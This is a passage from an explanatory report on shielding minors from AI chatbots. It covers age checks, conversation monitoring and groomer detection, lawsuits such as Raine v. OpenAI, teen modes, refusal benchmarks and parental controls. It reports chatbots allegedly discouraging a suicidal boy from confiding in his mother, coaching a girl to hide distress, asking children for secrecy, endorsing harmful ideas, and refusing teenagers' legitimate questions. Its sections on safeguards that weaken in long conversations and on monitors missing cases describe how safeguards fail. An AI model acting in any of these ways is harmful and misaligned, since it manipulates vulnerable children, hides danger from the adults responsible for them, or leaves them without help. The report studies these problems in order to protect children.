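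Companies can avoid much of this. Two in the trial could estimate age on the user's own device, so the picture never left it, and most others said they deleted images after use. Persona, which handles checks for OpenAI, deletes selfies and documents within seven days. These measures depend on companies keeping their promises, and stored images can still be stolen before they are deleted.

Inferring a user's age avoids photographs, but users can object that the company has to analyse their private conversations with a chatbot. An adult who dislikes this can verify their age through another company, Persona, if the option is available for their account, and OpenAI then stops predicting it. However, they have to show Persona their face or identity card. Someone who confides in a chatbot about their health may be uncomfortable with both options.

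Document checks shut out people without official identification, and the Australian testers note that Indigenous people, recent migrants and the young are less likely to have it. They recommend facial estimation as an alternative. But if the *Guardian*'s analysis is right, facial estimation is also less accurate for Indigenous people, so some of the people it misjudges will have no document to correct the error. Offering several methods and an appeal to a human would help. A failed check also does much less harm to an adult if it leads to a more cautious chatbot than if it cuts off access to the service altogether.

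Strict checks could also push minors toward services without them. After the Australian law took effect, the share of children who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and more children used Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted. Use of Reddit also rose, even though it was on the list. eSafety could not tell whether the law had caused these shifts or whether children's habits were changing anyway.

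The same children did not use AI chatbots significantly more often than before. This slightly eases the fear that a social media ban would drive lonely children to AI companions, but most of the children still had access to social media and so had little reason to look for a substitute. The finding also doesn't show what teenagers would do if they lost a favourite companion chatbot and looked for another. Supporters of age checks can reply that many children will not bother to switch, and that regulators can pursue the services that attract those who do. Small companion apps would be the hardest to pursue, since new ones can appear faster than regulators can investigate them.

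## Monitoring conversations for signs of manipulation

Many minors pass age checks as adults, but a company may still notice from a conversation that a user is in danger. Large chatbot companies run software that looks for signs of self-harm, violence and sexual abuse in what users write and upload. Whether this protects a child depends as much on how people respond to the warnings as on how well the software works.

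### From a message to an action

A *classifier* is a program that sorts items into categories. OpenAI's moderation software gives every message and uploaded image a probability for categories such as self-harm, violence and sexual content, according to the *First Amended Complaint* in Raine v. OpenAI, a lawsuit over the death of a Californian boy. The software flags a message if the probability exceeds a threshold chosen by the company. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless messages.

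After a monitoring system flags a conversation, a person or another program has to decide whether the flag is correct and what to do about it. The company can show the user a helpline number, end the chat, close the account, alert a parent or call the police.

Gizmodo described how OpenAI monitored conversations in 2025. If its software detected a user planning to harm others, human reviewers read the conversation and could report an imminent threat to the police. For users who wrote about harming themselves, OpenAI relied on the chatbot, which it had trained to acknowledge their feelings and steer them toward help. According to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, the company said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

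OpenAI handles child sexual abuse differently, reporting illegal images and cases of child endangerment to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearinghouse that reviews the reports and passes them to police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026. The number of offenders must be lower, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or the same image.

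### One message or a whole conversation

Software that judges each message separately can't tell whether a request for secrecy is part of a pattern. A request to keep something from a parent may concern a birthday present. The same request is more suspicious if it comes every few days, along with complaints about the child's friends and questions about when she will be alone.

One way to judge a whole conversation is to score each message separately, then count the account's flags and check whether they are becoming more frequent. This takes little computing power, but a teenager writing a horror novel will collect many flags. Another way is to give a language model the full text and ask what is happening. This takes more computing power but can account for context. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that people also write about violence in fiction, history and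 politics, or because they are afraid.

*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared how parents and specialists in developmental psychology judged real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters. The parents tended to treat a single event, such as a mention of suicide or some flirting, as high risk, while the specialists looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. The main study interviewed only eight parents and 13 specialists, too few to show how common each way of judging is. A company that bases its alerts on what parents notice would probably send far more of them than the specialists would want.

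A chatbot's own safeguards can also become less effective over a long conversation. The Raine complaint cites OpenAI's published test results for GPT-4o, the model the boy used. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests and 73.5% in longer conversations. The longer tests may have contained harder questions, so length may not explain the whole difference. But OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew.

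### Software that looks for human groomers

Researchers were trying to detect grooming automatically long before children talked to chatbots. The best-known test is PAN-2012, a competition in which teams had to find sexual groomers in chat logs. The test data contained more than 200,000 users, of whom 254 were groomers. The winning team first filtered out conversations that looked harmless, then worked out which person in each remaining conversation was the groomer. It named 204 users, 200 of whom were groomers.

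A result this good is unlikely on a real service. The groomers' chats came from Perverted-Justice, whose adult volunteers posed as children, while the harmless chats came from other places, including public chat rooms and a site where strangers talk at random. A program can score well on such data by learning to recognize Perverted-Justice chats, without learning much about grooming. The collection also lacked the conversations most likely to cause false alarms, such as a 15-year-old flirting with a boyfriend. Zhang and colleagues warn that grooming can be hard to distinguish from friendship or romance.

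Software trained on these old decoy chats may also miss a groomer who writes in current slang, or one whose victim, unlike a decoy, hesitates, changes the subject and goes silent for a week.

In most such tests the program can read the whole conversation before it decides. A parent needs the warning while there is still time to act, so researchers have developed *early-detection* measures, which give a program less credit for a correct alarm the more messages it needed. If two programs each catch eight groomers out of ten, one after about 30 messages and the other after 300, their recall is the same but the first gets a higher early-detection score. Decoy chats inflate this score too, because many of the men in them raised sex early. A groomer who spends two months talking about football and homework gives the software very little to detect.

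Zhang and colleagues summarise two attempts to use more than individual messages. Bours and Kulsrud compared five kinds of classifier on single messages, on everything one author had written and on whole conversations. A neural network using word counts, with more weight given to unusual words, did best. Michalopoulos and colleagues built a system that estimated risk from a user's history, a personality assessment and how long a child had been exposed to a contact, and notified several people when the risk passed a threshold. Newer detectors use language models, which can take in context that word counts miss. But if researchers train and test them on the same decoy chats, higher scores are still weak evidence that they would work better on real children's conversations.

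### Whether such software would catch a chatbot

A detector trained on human groomers would probably flag a chatbot that starts a sexual scene or calls a relationship special and secret, because groomers do the same. But chatbots seldom check who is supervising the child and have no real meeting to arrange, so a detector that relied on those signs would underestimate the danger.

Reviewing everything one author has written can expose a man who contacts 40 children from one account, but it makes little sense for a model that writes to millions of people. A company could instead treat each of the model's personas as a separate author. If one persona asks hundreds of users to keep secrets, the company can see the pattern even though each parent sees only one chat.

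OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, has the usual focus on online predators. It announces a tool that detects abuse images, interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour, and support for investigators. These could help with human offenders who use ChatGPT, but an AI persona that talks a girl out of seeing her friends produces no illegal image and has no account to ban.

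Software that monitors only the user's messages can also miss manipulation, because a child who has just agreed to hide something may write a short, cheerful reply. The Raine complaint covers both sides of the conversation and alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as the boy did. Even this measure is ambiguous, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide.

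A chatbot should be easier to monitor than a human groomer in one respect, because the company can check each reply before the child sees it, which nobody can do with a groomer's messages. The company also has no reason to protect the chatbot's privacy. If the check wrongly flags a harmless reply, the chatbot writes another one and the user waits a second longer. False alarms about a user can do far more harm. Deciding what to look for is the hard part, since a dangerous suggestion such as Alexa's penny challenge need not involve any emotional pressure.

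### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time when the thing it looks for is rare. *Precision* is the share of flags that are real, and it depends on three quantities. *Recall* (r) is the share of real cases the detector catches, the *false positive rate* (f) is the share of harmless conversations it flags, and the *base rate* (b) is the share of all conversations that are real cases. Then

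precision = rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b)).

The numerator is the share of all conversations that the detector flags correctly, and the denominator is the share it flags in total. If a chatbot or a person is manipulating a child in 100 out of a million conversations, b is 0.0001, and a detector with 90% recall catches 90 of those 100. The other 999,900 conversations involve no such manipulation, and the number of false alarms among them depends on the false positive rate.

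| False positive rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

At this base rate, a false positive rate of 1% means that more than 99 flags in 100 are wrong. Reviewers who spent ten minutes on each flag would need about 1,700 hours to find the 90 real cases. Reviews may take longer than that, since some of the Character.AI logs that Yu and colleagues collected took up to 40 minutes to read.

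For the same reason, a detector's *accuracy*, the share of all its judgments that are right, is a poor measure of how well it detects rare events. According to the Raine complaint, OpenAI states in its documentation that its moderation tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. In the example above, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

The winning PAN-2012 program wrongly flagged only four users out of more than 200,000. If it could repeat that on a real service, its precision at this base rate would be about 80%, and false alarms would largely stop being a problem. It therefore matters a great deal whether results on decoy chats hold for real ones.

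A company can also run a second, slower check on the flagged conversations. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the real cases among the 10,089 flags in the table's top row and only 1% of the harmless ones. About 81 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, and precision rises from under 1% to 45%. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, if the first program wrongly flags a novel about suicide, the second may well do the same, and perhaps a tired reviewer will too.

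The base rate of 100 in a million is illustrative. Conversations about self-harm are probably much more common, which would make precision higher. If one conversation in 100 were a true case, about half of those flagged by the detector with a 1% false positive rate would be true cases. How much precision a company needs depends on what it does about flagged conversations. Showing a helpline number to 10,000 people who don't need it does little harm, but few people would accept police visits to 10,000 homes to find 90 children.

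### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 181 of them scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age, and by March he was using it for nearly four hours a day. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him, although ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books.

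If the figures are right, the main failure came after the flags. Even a 90% threshold would have produced 23 warnings about one account, and the increase over four months is stronger evidence than any single message. A novelist's account could show high scores too, so the numbers alone would have justified having a person read the conversation, but not calling anyone.

Detection may also have failed on his last photograph. The complaint alleges that the software had recognised injuries in photographs he sent in March and April, but gave the last one, which showed his preparations, a self-harm score of 0%. A system that also considered the account's history could have detected the risk without recognising what the photograph showed.

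OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI's account and the family's are compatible on the facts. More than 100 suggestions to get help mean that the model often responded to the danger, which supports both OpenAI's claim that it tried to help and the family's claim that its systems could detect that he was at risk. They disagree about whether repeating a suggestion that has not worked is an adequate response.

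### Emma Doe v. Google

In November 2026 a North Carolina family sued Google over its Gemini chatbot's conversations with a 13-year-old girl, whom the complaint calls Emma Doe. In this case an alert did reach the parents, but it didn't come from Google. Her school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app, but its Chromebook laptops still gave her access to AI Mode, a version of Gemini inside Google's search engine, according to The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). The family alleges that over several months Gemini convinced her that she had serious psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her on hiding her distress.

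According to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), a student started a document titled "Funeral" on 13 February and returned to it over the following month. On 17 March the school's monitoring software flagged the document. Her mother, who was away from home, logged into the school account and watched her write a suicide note until her father reached her. The complaint alleges that Google's own products never issued an alert.

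The software flagged what Emma had written in the document, not the conversations that allegedly led to it, and it did so more than a month after she started. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, says that the school had misconfigured the software, so the alert went to a counsellor who had left nine months earlier but contacted the parents anyway. The New Indian Express reports only that the school notified the parents.

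Google told Gizmodo that it was reviewing the claims. *Lawsuit Claims Student’s Google AI Use Turned Into ‘Life-Threatening Obsession’* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes the company as saying Search shows hotline information when a query suggests a crisis. Emma may well have seen this information, but showing a child a hotline number does not alert an adult. In separate tests, Common Sense Media found that Google's AI search features missed signs of suicide risk.

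The lawyers also allege that Google gives ordinary users full transcripts of their chats but withholds them from student accounts. If so, neither the school nor the parents could have read the conversations.

If the family's account is right, Emma's case is good evidence that a school alert can prevent a death, but it doesn't show how well such software works in general. People rarely sue over false alarms, so a lawsuit doesn't show how many other documents the program flagged that year or how many children in danger it missed.

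### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). She was 17 or 18 when OpenAI banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. The published facts do not establish that the chatbot urged her to do anything, but the case is the best-documented example of what happens between a company flagging a user and calling the police.

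According to a letter from OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) to the Canadian government, automated software detected the attacker's account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered banning it and referring it to the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After the attack, the company discovered that the attacker had used a second account.

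Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to call the police. Edelson is a law firm that represents the Raine family, so it has an interest in making OpenAI look bad, but its version is consistent with O'Leary's. The software and the reviewers both did their jobs, and the decision about calling the police depended on where the company had set its threshold. Closing the account also stopped OpenAI from seeing what she wrote there, and it didn't alert anyone who might have talked to her.

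By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring cases. It no longer expects a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account under the new rules. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police.

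Looser criteria for referring users to police should catch more real threats, but they will also send police to more people who were only venting. OpenAI has published little that would let outsiders judge this tradeoff. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or roughly one for every four or five million weekly users, without a breakdown. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison, and says regular reports will begin in early 2027. Those reports would be much more useful if they also gave the number of accounts reviewed and what the police found.

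The law is unsettled. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in September, alleging a duty to warn the police. No court has ever applied such a duty to an AI company, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting (paNOW, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

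### Alerts to parents

When a child is in trouble, a parent is usually a more natural person to alert than the police. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, can alert a parent with a linked account if the company sees signs of acute distress. Five months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no figures. Engagement would show only that parents use the controls. Testing whether the alerts help children would require knowing how many were sent, how many were right and what the families did next.

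Adam Raine's case is the strongest argument for alerting parents. According to the complaint, he told ChatGPT that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury, and later that he wanted someone to find out and stop him. ChatGPT allegedly advised him against opening up to her. His parents would have learned from an alert what he was trying to tell them himself, and a teenager in that position has not chosen to keep it private from them.

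The parents and specialists whom Yu and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much to report. Parents wanted notifications about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, with summaries and advice on how to raise the subject. The specialists preferred to involve other people only in a crisis and otherwise rely on safeguards within the chat. The specialists' approach would produce fewer false alarms, but would do nothing about a persona that has just asked a child to keep a first, trivial secret. In that case, a company could correct the persona without notifying anyone.

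Privacy is the most general objection. Zhang and colleagues note that monitoring tools need access to teenagers' personal data and may share it with parents or platforms. Chatbot companies already process every message to answer it, so the additional intrusion comes mainly from human reviewers and whoever receives the alert. Companies can limit this intrusion by sending alerts that name the kind of danger without including the conversation, but parents would then know less about how to respond and might not be able to tell when an alert is false.

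Monitoring may also discourage teenagers from asking for help. Those who expect a chatbot to alert their parents may say nothing, or move to one that won't. Yu and colleagues cite research in which 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave one star, with complaints about damage to family relationships. That figure probably overstates the resentment an occasional alert would cause, because people who write reviews are often the angriest users and those apps restrict far more than a crisis alert does. A company can reduce the fear by telling teenagers beforehand exactly what triggers an alert. An experiment on existing users could test whether they would still confide less.

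An alert to parents could endanger a child whose home is unsafe. A violent father could learn from it that his son has been describing the violence, or hostile parents could learn that their daughter is gay. The second risk is realistic because some parents Yu and colleagues interviewed worried about chatbots contradicting their family's beliefs on sexual identity. A human reviewer who reads the conversation before sending an alert can check whether the parent is part of the danger, but may miss this if the child mentioned it weeks earlier.

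Letting the child name another adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would avoid some of these cases. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adult users designate a trusted contact, and this could also work for teenagers. Companies and schools would have to keep checking that the chosen person can still receive alerts, since Emma's school had let Emma's alert go to a former employee.

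## Limits on chatbot behaviour, parental controls and teaching

An alert usually comes after a conversation has gone wrong. Companies can act earlier by ending minors' access to a chatbot or changing what it writes to them. Parents can restrict its use at home, and schools can teach pupils what to expect from it. Researchers know more about what chatbots write under these safeguards than about what children do in response.

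### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters within four weeks (Nolan, 2025). It had already tried parental controls and stricter content filters, according to The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026). It also limited teenagers to two hours a day before the full restriction took effect on 25 November.

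Character.AI then offered teenagers "Stories", in which they pick characters and a genre and make choices as the plot develops. A structured plot gives a character fewer chances to ask for secrecy. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* reports that the company also promised not to reuse sensitive content from old chats, but that safety advocates were unconvinced.

The evidence on where these users went is anecdotal. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives, and smaller developers trying to attract them. It reported that on one small service, Seewa.AI, about a third of user-uploaded photographs carry an "intimate" tag. A teenager who moved to such a service may have left a company under heavy legal scrutiny for one that regulators hardly notice. But people who ask for alternatives on Reddit are probably more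 attached to chatbots than most, and a teenager who switched to ChatGPT or stopped would not appear in those threads.

Some teenagers may have kept using Character.AI despite its age rules. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use the service, describes enforcement of those rules as weak and says that, anecdotally, young people still gain access.

The withdrawal also hurt some users. In WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*, a 13-year-old says she is losing her memories with the chatbots, and another teenager describes crying for days. Namvarpour and colleagues cite researchers who argue that people who lose a companion need notice, support and a way to keep their chat history. Character.AI gave about four weeks' notice.

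Records of what children had confided remained after the chats ended. State attorneys general say that Character.AI's bankruptcy sale includes chat histories from 2.1 million accounts belonging to minors. The number of children could be higher or lower, because some minors register as adults and some have several accounts. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* that they could export their data or delete their accounts, which families may want to do before the service is sold.

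### Teen modes and rules of conduct

A company can instead keep minors as users and change how the chatbot treats them, using hidden instructions, further training or a separate program that checks each reply. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers has stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chat, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). These protections apply only to minors whom OpenAI identifies as minors.

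A ban on chatbots claiming to be human is much easier to enforce than a ban on romantic role-play. The claim is false in almost any context, and testers can count violations. To enforce a ban on romantic role-play, they have to distinguish a chatbot boyfriend from help with a scene in *Romeo and Juliet*. The parents and specialists whom Yu and colleagues interviewed judged romantic conversations partly by the character's age and by whether the young person or the AI was leading.

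Whether secrecy is harmful depends even more on context, since a child planning a surprise party has a good reason for it. A narrower rule would forbid the chatbot from asking for secrecy about itself or suggesting that a child hide something from a parent. The company could more easily stop the chatbot from making children feel guilty for leaving, because goodbyes are easy to recognise and the chatbot could answer each one with a short, friendly farewell.

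Such rules would have prevented many of the worst replies in ParentsTogether Action's tests, but not a suggestion like Alexa's penny challenge. Little is also known about how the rules affect children's actions, since Kim and colleagues' comparison of two chatbot styles did not test compliance.

The experts Neugnot-Cerioli consulted worried about chatbots that validate everything a user writes. Adolescents learn partly from disagreement and embarrassment with other people, and a chatbot that spares them both may weaken their judgment over time. This is a reason to make chatbots for teenagers disagree more often, although teenagers may like them less.

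### Benchmarks of replies to minors

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring method, which researchers can run on any model. An, Zhang and colleagues (*CR4T*, 2026) gave 513 prompts to four models that anyone can download. Twenty of the prompts were harmless ones they added, and the rest came from Safe-Child-LLM and MinorBench, two benchmarks about children and adolescents.

| Model | Unsafe replies | Refusals |
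|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The differences in unsafe replies are small in absolute terms, since 0.4% is two replies and 2.9% is 15. These models are also much weaker than those behind the most popular chatbots of 2026, so the scores are little evidence of what a teenager would see in ChatGPT.

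Even the worst of these scores looks reassuring next to ParentsTogether Action's results on Character.AI, but each benchmark test is a single question to a model with no persona and no history with the user. An and colleagues also used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, to decide which replies were unsafe, and it could easily miss a polite reply that encourages a child to depend on the chatbot.

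Chatbots fail more often in tests that press them for approval. Netsafe's *Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), a report by an online safety organisation and its partners, describes a 2025 study in which fictional distressed adolescents asked chatbots to endorse clearly harmful ideas. About a third of the chatbots actively endorsed the ideas, and none opposed all of them. This study is probably a better guide than the benchmark to how chatbots respond to a teenager who wants support for a bad plan.

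### Rewriting a reply instead of refusing

In An and colleagues' tests, the four models refused 237 times and gave 25 unsafe replies. The researchers regard a refusal as a failure too, because it can leave a worried teenager with no guidance. Their system, CR4T (Critique-and-Revise-for-Teenagers), rewrites both refusals and unsafe replies.

A classifier assigns the teenager's message to one of five subjects: sexual content, abuse of others, self-harm, risky or illegal behaviour, and drugs or alcohol. The chatbot then drafts a reply. If the draft is safe and helpful, the teenager receives it unchanged. If it is unsafe or a refusal, a language model rewrites it according to rules for that subject. For example, in a reply about alcohol, the model removes any advice on getting or hiding alcohol and adds health information without scolding.

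Rewriting with CR4T cut unsafe replies from 1.2% to 0.4% and refusals from about 11.6% to 3.75%, so most of the improvement came from answering questions that the models had refused. CR4T turned 177 of the 262 unsafe replies and refusals (68%) into safe answers, but the success rate ranged from 96% for Qwen to 34% for Llama.

It did worst on risky and illegal behaviour, where it fixed 62% of problem replies. This is the subject closest to getting a minor to break the law. Prompts involving manipulation or coercion were also harder to handle. Rewriting every reply worked less well than rewriting only the problem replies, and it raised Llama's refusals from 17% to 25%.

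No teenagers took part. Two other language models rated the problem replies before and after rewriting, and the replies' average score for constructive guidance rose from 3.65 to 4.09 out of 5. The two models' ratings agreed only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier chose the wrong subject about 15% of the time, which could lead the system to apply the wrong rules.

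Counting every refusal as a failure is also questionable. A girl who mentions self-harm and gets a refusal may conclude that nobody will talk to her about it, while a boy who is refused advice on sneaking alcohol into a party loses very little. Companies would do better to judge refusals by subject than to aim for the fewest refusals.

### Why protections weaken in long conversations

A language model bases each reply on the text of the conversation so far. At the start, the company's safety instructions make up a large part of that text. After three hours they are a small part, and much of the rest is the chatbot character's own earlier replies, whose pattern the model tends to continue. If the character has already asked the user to keep several small secrets, another such request fits that pattern.

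A chatbot can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a very long conversation it may drop or summarise the oldest messages, including one in which a child gave her age. Developers may not notice these problems if they test mainly with single questions, as CR4T's benchmark does. GPT-4o's weaker safety scores in longer conversations are consistent with this explanation.

Companies can limit how long users chat each day, as Character.AI did with its two-hour limit. But a chatbot that saves its history can continue the next day from where it stopped, so the relationship may carry over despite the limit. Replacing open-ended conversation with a structured story addresses the problem more directly, but it removes most of what users came for.

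Another approach is to check each reply with a separate program, which is less likely to be influenced by the story because it has not been playing the character. The program would also need to review the whole conversation periodically because, as Namvarpour and colleagues point out, the way a chatbot handles a relationship can be unsafe even if no single sentence is harmful.

### Reminders and breaks

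Some companion chatbots remind users that they are talking to AI or suggest taking a break. The reminder corrects users who think they are talking to a person, while the suggested break interrupts a conversation that may have become emotional or gone on too late.

Teenagers often know without a reminder that a chatbot is not a person, and Namvarpour and colleagues studied Reddit users who felt guilt or grief despite knowing this. A reminder could even do harm if it appeared just after a lonely teenager had confided something painful, because it might feel like a rejection. Younger children who think the persona is a person have more to gain from reminders.

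Breaks have a better rationale, since adolescents generally make better decisions when they are calm and rested. But a teenager can dismiss a pop-up in a second, and a persona that begs the user to come back would undo the effect of a break. The companies that Neugnot-Cerioli consulted were still asking how often to remind users and whether time limits were appropriate. The answers they received came from expert discussion rather than trials.

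A company could settle much of this by randomly varying the timing and wording of these messages. It would need to measure whether users return an hour later and what they talk about then, because counting only how many close the app after a message would overstate the message's effect.

### Parental controls

Parental controls let an adult change how a chatbot works on a child's account. Typical settings limit time, filter content and switch off notifications. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) is a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Ambrose prefers parental controls to a single rule for everyone because families and children differ.

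Parents can set controls only on products they know about. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared Reddit posts by parents and teenagers about young people's use of AI companions. Parents mentioned general assistants in 22% of their posts and teenagers in 20%, but parents mentioned companion platforms in only 24%, roughly half the teenagers' rate. Among posts that named a platform, 62% of teenagers' posts and 40% of parents' posts named Character.AI.

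Only 62 of the parents' posts named a platform, so that last figure is imprecise. A parent may also know a product's name without mentioning it. But parents who write about AI companions online are presumably more alert to them than most. Most of those who described sexual role-play had found it afterwards, in their child's chat logs.

There is little evidence on whether the controls reduce exposure to harmful replies. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa mentions a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning while testers held deliberately high-risk conversations with ChatGPT. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result gives parents reason not to take the absence of a warning as proof that a child's conversations are safe.

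The harm to trust is better documented, although mostly for older technology. Research reviewed by Yu and colleagues found that restriction and monitoring had limited effect online, and that excessive surveillance damages trust and hinders teenagers' independence. In one line of this research, most of the Android safety apps gave parents control instead of helping teenagers manage their own behaviour. Letting family members oversee one another also worked poorly, because teenagers felt uncomfortable monitoring parents who they thought lacked technical skill.

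These findings apply more to reading a child's conversations than to changing settings. A parent who turns off late-night notifications learns nothing private. For most families, it makes sense to start with settings like this one, agree on them with the teenager, and read conversations only if they have a specific concern.

### Lessons for young people

Schools and regulators hope that children who understand manipulation will resist it. eSafety's *How AI is influencing new online risks for children and young people*, a guide for parents, recommends teaching children to question what they see, keep personal details out of AI tools, and speak up when something feels wrong. The advice is sensible, but the guide offers no evidence that teaching these skills changes what children do.

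Some lessons could fill gaps in what young people know about chatbots. Netsafe cites American research in which most young people recognised that a chatbot might use their messages for training, but only a minority understood that it can't reliably tell truth from falsehood. A child who learns this may be more willing to check a persona's advice with someone else.

Zhang and colleagues studied what people already know about resisting grooming. They showed 51 parents and 23 teenagers, from different families, ten simulated chats with a stranger. For each chat, participants wrote one reply they thought would make a teenager more vulnerable and one they thought would keep the teenager safe. In the protective replies, participants set boundaries, refused directly, showed awareness of the risk or avoided the request. They also tended to write firmer replies as the stranger's requests became more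 serious.

The results could help teachers write realistic lessons, but they are not evidence that such lessons work. The researchers told participants that the project was about unwanted sexual solicitation, and none of the participants had an existing friendship with the stranger. A 14-year-old who writes an excellent refusal in a survey may still give in to someone she has confided in for months. People decide differently when they are calm than when they are emotional, so better quiz scores should be treated only as a first step. A trial of a lesson would have to follow pupils for months and ask what they had actually done, such as ending a conversation, refusing a request or telling an adult.

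Lessons about human groomers also need some changes to cover chatbots. A pupil can leave a chatbot without explanation, and it has no feelings to hurt. Pupils who know this may still feel guilty, so besides explaining how the software works, teachers could have them practise closing the app while the chatbot is pleading with them.

### Whether young people would tell an adult

Much of this teaching ends with advice to tell a trusted adult. Netsafe asked 1,202 young New Zealanders, nearly all aged 13 to 17, whom they would go to first if something went wrong with AI. Only 31% chose a parent or caregiver, 24% chose a friend, and 24% said no one or were unsure. Very few chose a teacher, counsellor or helpline.

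Netsafe concludes that about two-thirds would not seek help from an adult, but the question does not fully support this, because someone who talks to a friend first may tell a parent later, perhaps at the friend's suggestion. The sample was self-selected and 70% female, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country. The results still suggest that lessons should teach pupils what to do when a friend confides in them.

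The main barriers were fear of getting into trouble, embarrassment and a belief that adults would not understand the technology. Adults can help reduce the fear of getting into trouble. eSafety's guide tells parents that a child under 16 who reports cyberbullying on a restricted platform will not get into trouble for being on it. Parents could make a similar promise about chatbots before anything happens, because a child who has already obeyed a harmful suggestion has the most reason to expect punishment.

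Respondents to the survey also reported which AI-related harms had affected them personally. The most common, at 11%, was becoming too reliant on an AI tool. At most 3.4% reported each of the harms closest to being led by an AI to carry out a task: acting on wrong or misleading information, spending more time or money than they had meant to, and sharing personal information and regretting it. These figures cover all kinds of AI and exclude any harm that respondents did not recognise.

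### Barring minors or making access safer

Child-safety groups have called for companies to keep minors off companion chatbots altogether. Robb, of Common Sense Media, notes that the organisation rates popular companion platforms, including Character.AI and Replika, "Unacceptable" for anyone under 18. In testimony to the US Senate, Torney (2025) argued that companions create dependency through human-like language, constant validation and questions that prolong the conversation, and that these techniques work particularly well on teenagers. If attachment is the main reason people use companions, companies would have to remove that appeal to make them safe.

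Opponents of a ban argue that it would also remove benefits. In The Week, the *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* researchers write that Character.AI's restriction blocked creative, playful and emotionally expressive uses along with the dangerous ones. Namvarpour and colleagues found that some users valued companions for comfort, exploring their identity and practising relationships. One young person quoted in *What Parents Can See* said a chatbot had told them their life was worth living. Ambrose accepts the need for regulation but wants targeted safeguards, research and better parental controls instead of a ban.

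Neither side has strong evidence about lasting effects. The evidence for benefits comes mostly from users' own accounts, and much of the evidence against companions comes from adult testers and undecided lawsuits. Most of the benefits don't require a persona that claims to love the user. A teenager can rehearse an apology or write a fantasy story with a chatbot that never asks for secrecy or pleads with her to stay.

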